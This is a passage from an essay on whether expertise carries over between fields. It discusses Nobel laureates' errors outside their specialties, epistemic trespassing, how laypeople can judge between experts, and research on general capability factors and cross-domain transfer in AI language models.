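Two randomised trials at the Mayo Clinic then compared ten grams of oral vitamin C with a placebo and found no significant difference, as *Systematic Review of Intravenous Ascorbate in Cancer Clinical Trials* recounts. Pauling rejected the results. *The Result of Vitamin C Treatment of Patients with Cancer* describes a bitter public dispute in which each side accused the other of misconduct and incompetence.

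Pauling therefore accepted weak evidence at first and later refused to change his mind. His conclusion may still prove partly right. The Mayo patients took the vitamin only by mouth, and *Ascorbate as a Co-Factor for Fe- and 2-Oxoglutarate Dependent Dioxygenases* reports that infusion into a vein can produce blood levels 100 times higher. Researchers have since returned to intravenous doses. Even if those doses work, the 1976 comparison was poor evidence for them.

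Pauling's training may have contributed to his error. Samples of a pure compound are all alike, so a chemist seldom has to match the samples being compared. In the graduate-school study by Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, two years of chemistry did not improve students' statistical reasoning. But Pauling had also done medical research, and Kean credits him with working out the genetic roots of sickle-cell anaemia.

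### Shockley on race and intelligence

William Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for the transistor. By 1973 he was saying that his research led him "inescapably" to the view that Black Americans' lower average test scores were mainly hereditary, and that better living conditions could do little to raise them.

By Shockley's own account, in SPLC's *William Shockley*, his interest began with a newspaper story about an attacker with a reported IQ of 65 whose mother had 17 children. Shockley could think of no one he knew with a family that large. From his acquaintances, a very unrepresentative sample because he was a physicist, he concluded that the least intelligent people were having the most children.

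The larger argument fails at two steps. First, twin studies of the time, mostly of white families, suggested that differences in intelligence within that group were substantially genetic, but such findings don't establish what causes a gap between groups. If a gardener divides a bag of mixed seed between a plot of uniformly rich soil and a plot of uniformly poor soil, the differences in height within each plot are genetic, but the gap between the plots' averages comes entirely from the soil. Second, some hereditary conditions can be remedied. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages the brain, does little harm if a child eats a special diet from birth.

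Shockley knew that the question needed better data. *Racial Studies* (Science, 1967) describes his request for a study of adopted children from disadvantaged backgrounds, which could have helped separate the effects of heredity and environment. He nevertheless became certain of his answer. In 1976 the Genetics Society of America issued a resolution on the controversy, in which it found no convincing evidence for or against an appreciable genetic difference. *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy* (Serpico, 2021) examines this history.

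Missing knowledge may not fully explain Shockley's errors. A course in genetics covers the example of the seeds and the soil, but geneticists have made similar mistakes. In the first quarter of the twentieth century, most geneticists believed in hereditary mental differences between races, and Provine (1986), in *Geneticists and Race*, finds no change in that view before the Second World War. James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, made claims like Shockley's well into the twenty-first century.

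### Mullis on AIDS and Montagnier on water

Kary Mullis, a biochemist, won a Nobel Prize in 1993 for inventing the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a small amount of DNA billions of times. In his 1998 autobiography he denied that HIV causes AIDS, partly because the virus was barely detectable in patients. By then people had developed AIDS after transfusions of infected blood, and drugs that block the virus had sharply reduced deaths in rich countries. Laboratories were also measuring the virus in patients' blood, often with PCR, so his own invention had helped to refute the claim that it was barely detectable. He may have known little epidemiology, but he almost certainly knew enough to understand those measurements, so his main failure was refusing to change his mind.

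Luc Montagnier shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for discovering HIV. A year later he published a paper claiming that DNA from bacteria and viruses emits electromagnetic waves, even after extreme dilution. He told an interviewer that at a dilution of 10⁻¹⁸ no molecule of DNA remains, "and yet we detect a signal". He was right about the dilution. If a tube holds ten billion molecules, the chance that even one remains is about one in 100 million. But a signal that persists after the DNA is gone probably never came from the DNA. Electrical interference is a far more likely source than water retaining a memory of it.

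Montagnier later claimed to have recovered DNA from a tube of pure water that had stood near a tube containing DNA. PCR can amplify a single stray molecule, so contamination is the first possibility to exclude. The immunologist Jacques Benveniste's evidence for water memory had already failed in 1988, when investigators repeated his experiment without knowing which samples were which.

Montagnier erred mainly by accepting weak evidence, and those around him did not correct him. Lilienfeld and colleagues report that the 2009 paper appeared in a journal he had founded and edited, which accepted it two days after submission. The physics was outside his field, but virologists routinely guard against contamination. He also promoted untested remedies for AIDS, the disease he knew best.

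### The "Nobel disease"

Some writers call this pattern the "Nobel disease". In *The Nobel Disease*, Basterfield, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2020) profile eight laureates who held "weird ideas" with conviction. They define weird ideas as claims that are highly implausible given existing knowledge, that essentially all experts reject, and that rest mostly on anecdotes or uncorroborated evidence. A book chapter by the same researchers brings the total to 21. They call the cases existence proofs that brilliance and irrational belief can occur in the same person, and conclude that critical thinking can be "surprisingly domain-specific".

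The list of laureates shows that brilliant people can believe nonsense, but few people doubt that. The conclusion that reasoning skill is specific to a field requires laureates who reasoned well inside their field and badly outside it, and several on the list don't fit. Egas Moniz is listed for promoting lobotomy, which won him the prize. Louis Ignarro, who won for research on nitric oxide, promoted a supplement intended to raise the body's nitric oxide and received at least $15 million from the company that sells it. Money may explain his case better than any limit on his reasoning.

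Basterfield and colleagues admit that nobody knows how representative their cases are and that an author can easily cherry-pick them. They also say that we probably lack rigorous data on whether laureates err more than other scientists. Their 21 cases are about 3.5 percent of the more than 600 science laureates, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody has examined the other laureates in the same way and some of the 21 may not meet the definition. They include the physicist J. J. Thomson, for example, because he was interested in psychic phenomena and belonged to a society that investigated them. People compile these lists by looking for failures, so the lists leave out laureates who reason well outside their field.

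A list like this would exist even if skill carried over fairly well. Suppose that the correlation of 0.39 between experts' calibration inside and outside their specialty also held for scientists' judgement, and that laureates stood three standard deviations above their colleagues in their own field. About one in ten laureates would still be below average in any given other field, or some 60 out of 600. Believing in water memory is a much worse failure than being below average, but with so many people and so many fields, we should expect a few failures that severe.

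To find out whether laureates err more often, researchers would have to choose a sample of people rather than collect known errors. They could match each laureate with a scientist of the same age, country and discipline who was nominated but didn't win. Kean mentions a similar comparison of lifespans, in which winners lived about two years longer than nominees. The researchers would ask everyone about the same claims, chosen in advance, because a search of newspapers would find more errors by laureates simply because newspapers quote them more. For scientists who have died, raters who don't know who won could assess equal samples of what each wrote outside their field, counting good ideas as well as bad. To test whether scientific ability protects against such errors at all, the study would also need educated adults who aren't scientists.

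### Outsiders who were right

It would be just as easy to list scientists who succeeded outside their field. Luis Alvarez won the 1968 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on subatomic particles. In 1980 he and three colleagues proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. His son Walter, a geologist, had shown him a thin layer of clay that formed at the time of the extinction. Alvarez suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites, to find out how long the layer had taken to form. The team found about 30 times the background level. They considered whether the iridium came from an exploding star, but rejected the idea when they found none of a type of plutonium that the star should have left behind. In 1991, researchers identified a buried crater of the right age in Mexico.

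Alvarez worked on a question that was partly physics, with a geologist and two nuclear chemists as co-authors, and he dropped one of the team's ideas when a measurement ruled it out. Pauling also worked with a specialist, so collaboration alone doesn't explain the difference.

Alfred Wegener, who trained as an astronomer and worked as a meteorologist, argued in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. The continents did move, but the forces he proposed were far too weak to move them. Most geologists resisted the theory until the 1960s. According to American Scientist, one obstacle was the belief that the solid Earth cannot flow, which Perry had disputed in 1895.

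For decades, Wegener's theory nearly met the definition of a weird idea, because it seemed physically impossible and most specialists rejected it. It differed from Montagnier's only in the quality of the evidence, so a person who can't judge that evidence can't tell the two apart by the scientists' credentials or the experts' reactions.

### Why eminent scientists go wrong

Temperament may play a part. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite research in which the more creative scientists were also more confident, dominant and open to new ideas. Someone who won a prize by ignoring doubters may also ignore them when they are right. This explanation would fit Brian Josephson, who won the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physics and later championed telepathy and cold fusion. He became a follower of the founder of transcendental meditation in the late 1960s, while still in his twenties, so neither age nor the prize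 can have started his interest in unorthodox ideas about the mind.

Age explains other cases better. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Hansson (2020) cites, said that older scientists can become administrators, do mediocre work in their old field, or enter new fields they haven't mastered, and that the last is all too common. Pauling and Montagnier were in their mid-seventies when they published the studies described here. But Alvarez was in his late sixties when he proposed the asteroid impact, and Kelvin was in his thirties when he made his best-known estimate of the Earth's age. Kelvin's age might help explain why, at 70, he dismissed Perry, but not the false premise behind that estimate.

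Famous experts are asked for opinions outside their field, and people hesitate to challenge them. Kean quotes the economist Milton Friedman, another laureate, as saying he was asked about everything from a cure for the common cold to the value of a letter signed by John F. Kennedy. Perry used to tell friends it was "hopeless to expect" that Kelvin had made an error in calculation. Yet a lack of criticism can't be the whole explanation, because neither Pauling nor Shockley gave way when criticized. Pauling's opponents attacked him in public, and *Academy group will review Shockley notion*, a news report of the time, describes a "closed-door shouting match" over Shockley's proposals at the National Academy of Sciences.

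Fame may also simply make ordinary errors more visible. Suppose a laureate and an unknown colleague each have a 1 percent chance of making a foolish claim each time they comment outside their field. If reporters ask the laureate 50 times and the colleague once, the laureate has about a 40 percent chance of at least one recorded foolish claim, compared with 1 percent for the colleague. This explanation doesn't require laureates' minds to be unusual, so it should be the default until someone compares laureates with nominees. The stubbornness fits this explanation too, because myside bias is common among people of all abilities. Lilienfeld and colleagues suggest that very clever people are especially good at arguing themselves into false beliefs, but the evidence that ability makes such bias worse has mostly failed to replicate.

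### What an error outside the laboratory reveals

Two essays draw opposite lessons from cases like these. In *Outside the Laboratory*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an apprentice shepherd who can count sheep but not apples. We would suspect that the shepherd had never understood counting. Yudkowsky thinks the same of a scientist who runs careful experiments at work but believes in spirits at home. He thinks this scientist has learned experimentation as a ritual, without understanding that nobody can learn about the world without observing it. He therefore wonders whether to trust the scientist even in their own field, especially on open questions, where neither massive evidence nor social convention constrains their conclusions.

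This may be a fair criticism of Montagnier, whose signal without DNA should have troubled anyone who understood what a control is for. But people can understand a rule and still fail to notice that it applies, as when many students read the fortress story and then didn't use it to solve the tumour problem. The argument also doesn't fit Kelvin, who understood heat conduction well but was wrong about what the Earth is like inside. A scientist's strange belief outside the laboratory is only weak evidence of shallow understanding until we know what kind of error produced it.

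The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander takes the other side in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019). He imagines a black box that produces brilliant scientific ideas along with many false ones, and guesses that it would be the most valuable object in the world even if only 1 percent of its ideas were right, because people could test them. He compares thinkers to this box, arguing that one great insight is a reason to keep listening to someone, whatever else they believe, and that readers should judge each idea separately. His examples include Pauling and the biologist Lynn Margulis, who transformed cell biology but doubted that HIV causes AIDS.

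An idea is worth checking if the chance that it is right, multiplied by its value, exceeds the cost of checking it. This is often true for researchers. The Mayo Clinic could test Pauling's proposed cancer treatment with two trials, and a treatment that worked would have been worth far more than they cost. The condition holds much less often for people who act on an idea without testing it. In the early 2000s, South Africa's government, influenced by people who denied that HIV causes AIDS, delayed giving patients antiviral drugs, and many died who could have lived. A hospital that asks a physicist about a scan is in a similar position to that government, because it intends to act on the answer and may have no way to check it first.

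## When a record in one field justifies trust in another

A physicist's record in physics can give the hospital a reason to trust their verdict on the scan, but only through an argument with several premises:

1. The physicist has judged well in physics.
2. They did so because of some ability, and not by luck.
3. Judging the scan takes the same ability.
4. The physicist also has everything else that judging the scan takes.
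5. So the physicist will probably judge the scan well.

The argument can be weak even if most of its premises are fairly plausible, because all four must be true. Suppose the hospital is 90 percent sure that the physicist has judged well in physics. Assuming the earlier premises are true in each case, it is 90 percent sure that this record reflects ability, 70 percent sure that the scan calls on the same ability, and 40 percent sure that nothing else is missing. The chance that all four premises are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 23 percent. The physicist could still be right about the scan for some other reason, but then the record in physics wouldn't be what justified trusting them.

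### Whether the record shows skill

A professional can have a good reputation without a record of accurate judgements. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) point out that researchers who study experts' successes, as Klein did with firefighters and nurses, usually identify experts by asking their colleagues. This can separate the best members of a profession from the mediocre ones, but it doesn't show that even the best are accurate. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgements with those of a mechanical rule. The rule did better in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

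Even an accurate record may be luck. If 1,000 investors each have a 50 percent chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 of them will beat it five years running. Kahneman and Klein therefore argue that an experienced person's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters often meet both conditions, because a burning building is likely to show signs of weakness before it collapses. Stock traders do not, because a share's price already reflects any public information that it is about to rise. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in the same class as predicting share prices. This is probably too harsh, because Tetlock's specialists on nuclear weapons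 forecast better than generalists over 25 years.

Experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they meet these conditions. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who felt patients' tongues to predict which of them would develop typhoid. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. Cancer screening has a milder version of this problem. Doctors who see patients live longer after a scan finds their tumour will believe from experience that scans work, even if lead-time bias accounts for the whole difference. An oncologist's impressions from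 the clinic may therefore be no better a guide to screening than the physicist's guess, and the hospital would do better to ask someone who analyses screening trials.

These conditions matter most when the hospital has only the expert's word. If the physicist writes out a calculation, someone else can check it, so it matters much less whether the physicist has good instincts.

### Whether the new question takes the same skill

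The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions in which experience produces good judgement with those in which it doesn't. In Kahneman and Klein's summary, astronomers, physicists, chess masters, accountants, test pilots and livestock judges did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did poorly. The successful professions tend to deal with stable, predictable things, and their members find out when they are wrong. Many of the others have to predict what people will do.

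Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, concludes that competence depends on five things: domain knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills, decision strategies, and a task with suitable characteristics. Physicists who move to another field may keep their traits, skills and strategies, but most of their knowledge no longer applies, and they no longer work on the kind of task that made them reliable. A physicist who starts picking shares will probably do badly even after years of study, because picking shares is a different kind of task.

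Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared among both the good and the poor performers, because they were expert at only some parts of their work. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. An auditor who is reliable on unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. People are therefore often skilled at only part of their field, and their job title doesn't show which part.

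Two tasks can also look alike but require different knowledge. Researchers interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests detected them. A few of the signs these nurses relied on were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. An excellent nurse from an adult ward who trusted the adult signs would sometimes be confident but wrong about whether a newborn had an infection.

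The hospital can usefully ask which part of judging the scan resembles physics, and the physicist may be able to help answer. Kahneman and Klein observe that engineers, weather forecasters and others who get clear feedback and suffer directly from their errors usually decline to answer questions outside their competence.

### Judges inside and outside the law

People can have general ability and still lack something a new field requires. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, tested this with 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Each person decided two invented cases in which the wording of a law was unclear. In one, a group had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve, and participants had to decide whether this broke a ban on depositing junk or debris. Half of them read that the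 group was helping migrants who were crossing the border illegally, and the rest read that it was building a fence to keep migrants out.

The group's identity is irrelevant to whether a water container is junk, but it affected the public's answers. Among people who favoured hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77 percent found a violation when the group was helping migrants and 41 percent when it was building the fence. Among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility, the figures were 52 and 74 percent. The other case, about a police officer who leaked information to a family planning centre, likewise varied whether the centre supported or opposed abortion.

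The table shows how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values, averaged over both cases.

| Group | Effect of values (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

The judges' results were about twenty times more likely if values had no effect on them than if the effect was 10 points, but only about three times more likely than if the effect was 5 points. The judges may therefore have a small bias that the experiment did not detect.

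Participants also rated various risks to society. On global warming and the legalisation of marijuana, the judges and lawyers divided according to their values, as the public did. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training protects people from this bias only when they reason about law. They suggest that lawyers learn to notice the features of a case that matter and ignore the rest.

The evidence that judges resist bias within the law is stronger than the evidence that they lose this resistance outside it. In the legal cases, the researchers varied an irrelevant detail at random and measured its effect. Outside the law, they only asked judges for their opinions on risks such as climate change. Judges with different values might disagree about the climate because they read different newspapers, without misreading any evidence. A fairer comparison would give judges data to interpret,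 like the gun-control table from the numeracy experiments. The legal cases also had no agreed right answer, so the results show that judges were impartial but not that they were correct.

Some experts are no more consistent than outsiders, even on their own subject. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked professional philosophers and other academics whether to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley. To test for framing effects, they also asked them to choose between two responses to an epidemic. Question order and framing affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as the other academics'. Making people wait and think about other versions of the case didn't reduce these effects. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a Daily Nous guest post about later research,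 order affected even philosophers who said they were experts on the topic, and other studies have confirmed the finding.

People never find out that their verdict on a moral puzzle such as the trolley problem was wrong, so it is not surprising that practice doesn't make these verdicts more stable. Philosophers may still be better than other people at constructing and criticising arguments, which the experiment didn't measure. A hospital that wants an ethicist's advice should ask for the argument as well as the verdict.

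### The case against trespassing

Ballantyne uses "epistemic trespassing" to mean passing judgement in a field where one lacks the necessary evidence or skills. His argument is about how much trespassers should trust their own opinions. Suppose the physicist knows that oncologists have relevant evidence, or skills for interpreting it, that physicists lack. The physicist then knows that the way they formed their own opinion is unreliable. This is a reason to be less confident that the scan saves lives, though it isn't evidence that it doesn't.

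One defence the physicist might offer, Ballantyne says, is that oncology has nothing relevant to add. This is sometimes true of a field, and Ballantyne dismisses astrology for this reason, but an outsider seldom knows enough to judge. Another defence is that the evidence from physics settles the question by itself. If so, the physicist should be able to explain why researchers still disagree.

Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that the physicist's skills carry over to medicine. He replies that the physicist has no record in medicine to support this. If a classical pianist claims they can play jazz without having studied it, we should ask them to play some. And even if the skills do carry over, the physicist still lacks the background knowledge and evidence to apply them to.

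Ballantyne relies here on the same transfer research that gives mixed results for teaching rules of evidence, but one of his examples is fairly encouraging. Historians and high school students tried to use conflicting documents to work out what had happened at a battle of the American Revolution. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods still did better than the students. Skill at judging sources seems to carry over at least to neighbouring fields, although the historians were also older and better educated. The physicist's claim is therefore more reasonable for a general rule, such as starting both measurements at the same point, than for a hunch about which treatments work.

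Ballantyne thinks people may investigate any question they like, provided they don't hold confident opinions too early. Experts can learn the other field, keep to the part of the question that falls within their own, or work with someone who knows the rest. He also allows them to make conditional claims. For example, the physicist can say that if patients would have died on the same day without the scan, the longer survival is an illusion.

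### What the critics reply

One objection is that many questions belong to no single field. Whether to offer the scan depends on oncology, statistics, economics and ethics, so if people should withhold judgement outside their own field, almost everyone on the committee should withhold it. Ballantyne largely accepts this. He suspects that "we must trespass to answer most important questions", and concludes that people should do so together. Watson (2022) argues in *Epistemic neighbors* that experts are justified in crossing boundaries more often than Ballantyne allows. But the objection doesn't justify a physicist in deciding alone, because someone with only one of the kinds of expertise a question needs has reason to consult people with the others.

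Another reply is that outsiders sometimes correct errors that a whole field shares. People who trained together tend to make the same assumptions, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks. The engineer Perry found the flaw in Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, and the physicist Alvarez helped explain the extinction of the dinosaurs. Ballantyne's rule allows for such cases by letting outsiders dismiss a field that has no reliable methods. But *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this exception persuades only people who already think the field is worthless. A psychologist could use the exception to dismiss religion or postmodernism as easily as Ballantyne dismisses astrology.

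Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, offer a better way to separate useful outsiders from cranks. They think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers suppose, but must also know whom to defer to and how. This means taking the field's opinions and existing debates very seriously as they think, though they can still disagree. The hospital can check for this by asking the physicist how oncologists would reply, and whether any have been asked.

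Accusing outsiders of trespassing can also protect a field from criticism. Noahpinion's blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. If a field's members define them, they can rule out any critic who lacks their training, including a statistician who has found a mistake in their statistics.

The charge of trespassing matters much more when an outsider asks to be trusted than when they offer an argument others can check. If an accountant points out that the two survival figures start from different dates, the hospital can check the dates, and the accountant's lack of medical training is irrelevant. If the accountant says the scan is useless but gives no reasons, the hospital has little to go on except that lack of training, which is a good reason not to take the accountant's word.

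### How a layperson can choose between experts

Suppose the physicist and an oncologist disagree, and the hospital's managers can't follow the technical details. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes five kinds of evidence laypeople can use in such cases.

The managers may be unable to judge whether a claim about tumour growth is true, but they can listen to the arguments and notice if one expert answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. This is some evidence that the first expert understands the question better, though it also favours people who are simply good at debating.

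They can also ask how many other experts agree with each side. The count is informative only to the extent that the experts reached their views independently. Suppose each expert is right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and the managers start at even odds. If three experts agree independently, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1. If two of them repeat what the third said, the odds remain 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that opinions which depend on each other can still add something. If someone chose carefully which expert to follow, that choice is a small piece of evidence.

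Credentials are a third kind of evidence, since they record other experts' judgment of a person's competence. They can show that someone has reached a certain standard in a field, but seldom which of two qualified people is right. Evidence of interests and biases, such as payments from the scanner's manufacturer, can lower the managers' trust in one expert without showing that the rival is correct. Such evidence is less useful when a whole field shares the same bias.

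Goldman is most hopeful about track records. A layperson who knows no astronomy can still check whether an eclipse came on the day an astronomer predicted, and a long run of correct predictions is hard to explain by luck. But a track record establishes reliability only on the kind of question the person has answered before, and many questions never get a clear answer.

These tests may be too weak to settle a dispute. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that laypeople in doubt can't count on reaching a better justified opinion by trying to judge which expert is more reliable. This seems right when two oncologists with similar records disagree. The tests work better between the oncologist and the physicist, because the physicist's credentials, track record and supporters all come from physics and so count for little here. Even then, the tests show only that the oncologist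 has more relevant evidence of expertise, and the oncologist may still have misjudged the scan. The managers would learn more by asking several people who have analysed screening trials and don't work together.

### From a mistake in one field to distrust in another

People also use errors in one field as a reason for distrust in another. A geologist who finds errors in a newspaper's report on earthquakes may stop trusting its reports on the economy, which the geologist can't check. This is reasonable if whatever caused the errors probably affects the economic reports too.

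Suppose 20 percent of newspapers are careless on every subject, and a newspaper's earthquake story gives the wrong date for a famous earthquake, which anyone could have caught by looking it up. If 40 percent of careless newspapers and 5 percent of careful ones would print such a mistake, the chance that this newspaper is careless rises from 20 percent to 67 percent (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04)). If the mistake is instead a subtle one about how faults slip, which 40 percent of careless newspapers and 30 percent of careful ones would make, the chance rises only to 25 percent (0.08 / (0.08 + 0.24)). The geologist may find the subtle mistake more annoying, but it is much weaker evidence that the economics pages are careless.

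A person needs several things at once to judge well, so a failure shows only that at least one of them was missing. If the person lacked knowledge of that field, the failure isn't evidence about their judgement in fields they do know. A forecaster who is poor at predicting hail may be excellent at predicting temperature. If the problem was dishonesty or a habit of not checking, it will probably appear elsewhere too. It is harder to tell whether stubbornness will carry over, because the people with the strongest myside bias on one issue were not reliably the most biased on another.

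When the cause of an error is unknown, some distrust is still justified. Tetlock's correlation of 0.39 between fields implies that people who are badly calibrated in one field will tend to be somewhat worse than average in another. But that figure comes from many forecasts per person, and a single mistake is much weaker evidence, particularly if it became known only because somebody went looking for it. If the physicist once invented data, the hospital should disregard their opinion of the scan unless someone else can verify it. But the hospital has no reason to trust them less for publishing a wrong measurement because of a faulty instrument, if they corrected it when they found out.

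## How far an AI model's abilities go together

A developer choosing an AI model has the same problem as the hospital, because a model that is good at mathematics may not be good at law. Researchers can study this by giving hundreds of models the same benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method) and analysing the results as psychologists analyse people's test scores. The same models tend to score highest on most benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence about any one model than it seems.

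### Extracting a general factor

Here are invented scores for six models on two benchmarks.

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2022 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2024 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 2024 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| F | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

To look for a general factor, researchers put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, called the first component. When two benchmarks have a positive correlation of r, the first component accounts for (1 + r)/2 of their total variance. Mathematics and law correlate at 0.92 in the table, so one number per model captures 96 percent of the variance in the two. Factor analysis is similar but is meant to explain only the variation that the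 benchmarks share.

Early studies disagreed about how many factors explain the differences in language models' abilities. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three in a sample of 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the benchmarks had an average loading of 0.81 on Ilić and Gignac's general factor, which accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that a few components captured nearly all the variation among models.

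Recent analyses mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 75 percent of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and that every benchmark loads above 0.76 on it. The research group Epoch AI finds that benchmarks in different categories correlate only slightly less than benchmarks in the same category (a median of 0.68 versus 0.79).

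Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's result from its index score. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that these predictions match the actual results very well, which suggests that one number is a good summary of a model's performance on these benchmarks. "Claudiness" is the main pattern that remains after general capability is removed. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than their general capability predicted at tasks that require acting over many steps, and worse at vision and mathematics.

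### What the factor measures

In the invented table, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law in every year. The correlation of 0.92 comes entirely from progress between years. Real data have the same problem. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period will correlate more strongly because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Size has a similar effect. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values learned in training. Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models scored higher on their general factor, with diminishing returns. A developer with more money can buy more computing power, collect more text, hire better engineers and train the model on more subjects, all of which can raise the model's scores in both mathematics and law. A general factor would then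 appear even if learning mathematics did not improve a model's legal reasoning.

The general capability factor predicts that a new, large model will be better than an old, small one at nearly everything, but it is much less useful for choosing among the best models, which are all large and recent. For example, if scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, and general capability accounts for 75 percent of the variance, then the variance is 400, of which 300 is general and 100 is specific to the benchmark. Two benchmarks therefore correlate at 300/400, or 0.75. If the general part of the scores has a standard deviation of only 3 points among the leading models, the general variance falls to 9 while the specific variance stays at 100, and the correlation drops to 9/109, or about 0.08. This is the same restriction of range found among professional physicists,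 but much more severe.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 90 percent of the variance among 19 models. In another comparison, however, scores for coding and difficult knowledge questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. Some of the weak correlations may be due to measurement error. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found substantial error in the scores of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard.

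The leading models have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 using subject-specific versions of Epoch's index. Astra led overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from 11 domains, including law, biology and chip design. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

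Even a perfect factor would only rank models, so it would not show whether the best one gives acceptable legal advice.

### Training a model on mathematics

Researchers can test whether learning one subject improves a model's performance in another by training copies of the same model in different ways. They can't do this with human experts.

Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science questions, coding and planning, and on everyday tasks such as following instructions. To measure transfer, they divided each model's relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain in mathematics. For example, if a model's mathematics score rises from 40 to 60 (a 50 percent gain) and its science score rises from 50 to 55 (a 10 percent gain), a fifth of the improvement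 has transferred. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics failed to transfer those gains to other domains.

These models differed in many ways besides their training in mathematics, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They used two methods to train copies of one mid-sized model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce worked solutions written by another model. In reinforcement learning, it generated its own solutions, and the training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. Both methods improved the model's mathematics, and reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other domains. The model trained on worked solutions often got worse at general tasks, a case of negative transfer.

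The likely reason is that the two methods change the model by different amounts. Huan and colleagues compared the models' internal activity and choice of words before and after training, and found large shifts after supervised fine-tuning and much smaller ones after reinforcement learning. Copying another model's solutions also means copying its wording and habits, including ones unrelated to mathematics. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that the more training changed a model's outputs on the new task, the more of its earlier abilities it lost. They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own outputs, which keeps the changes small.

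The experiment shows that training on mathematics alone can improve other abilities, so the general factor may reflect more than large budgets. Reinforcement learning on mathematics may teach a model to check its steps or try a second approach, and a model that has already read a great deal of law and science can use those habits in those fields too. The habits would not supply a missing fact about tumours. The experiment also used only one fairly small model from 2025. Leading developers now train on many subjects at once, so it is hard to say how much of a new model's legal ability came from training on mathematics.

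### Forecasting against people

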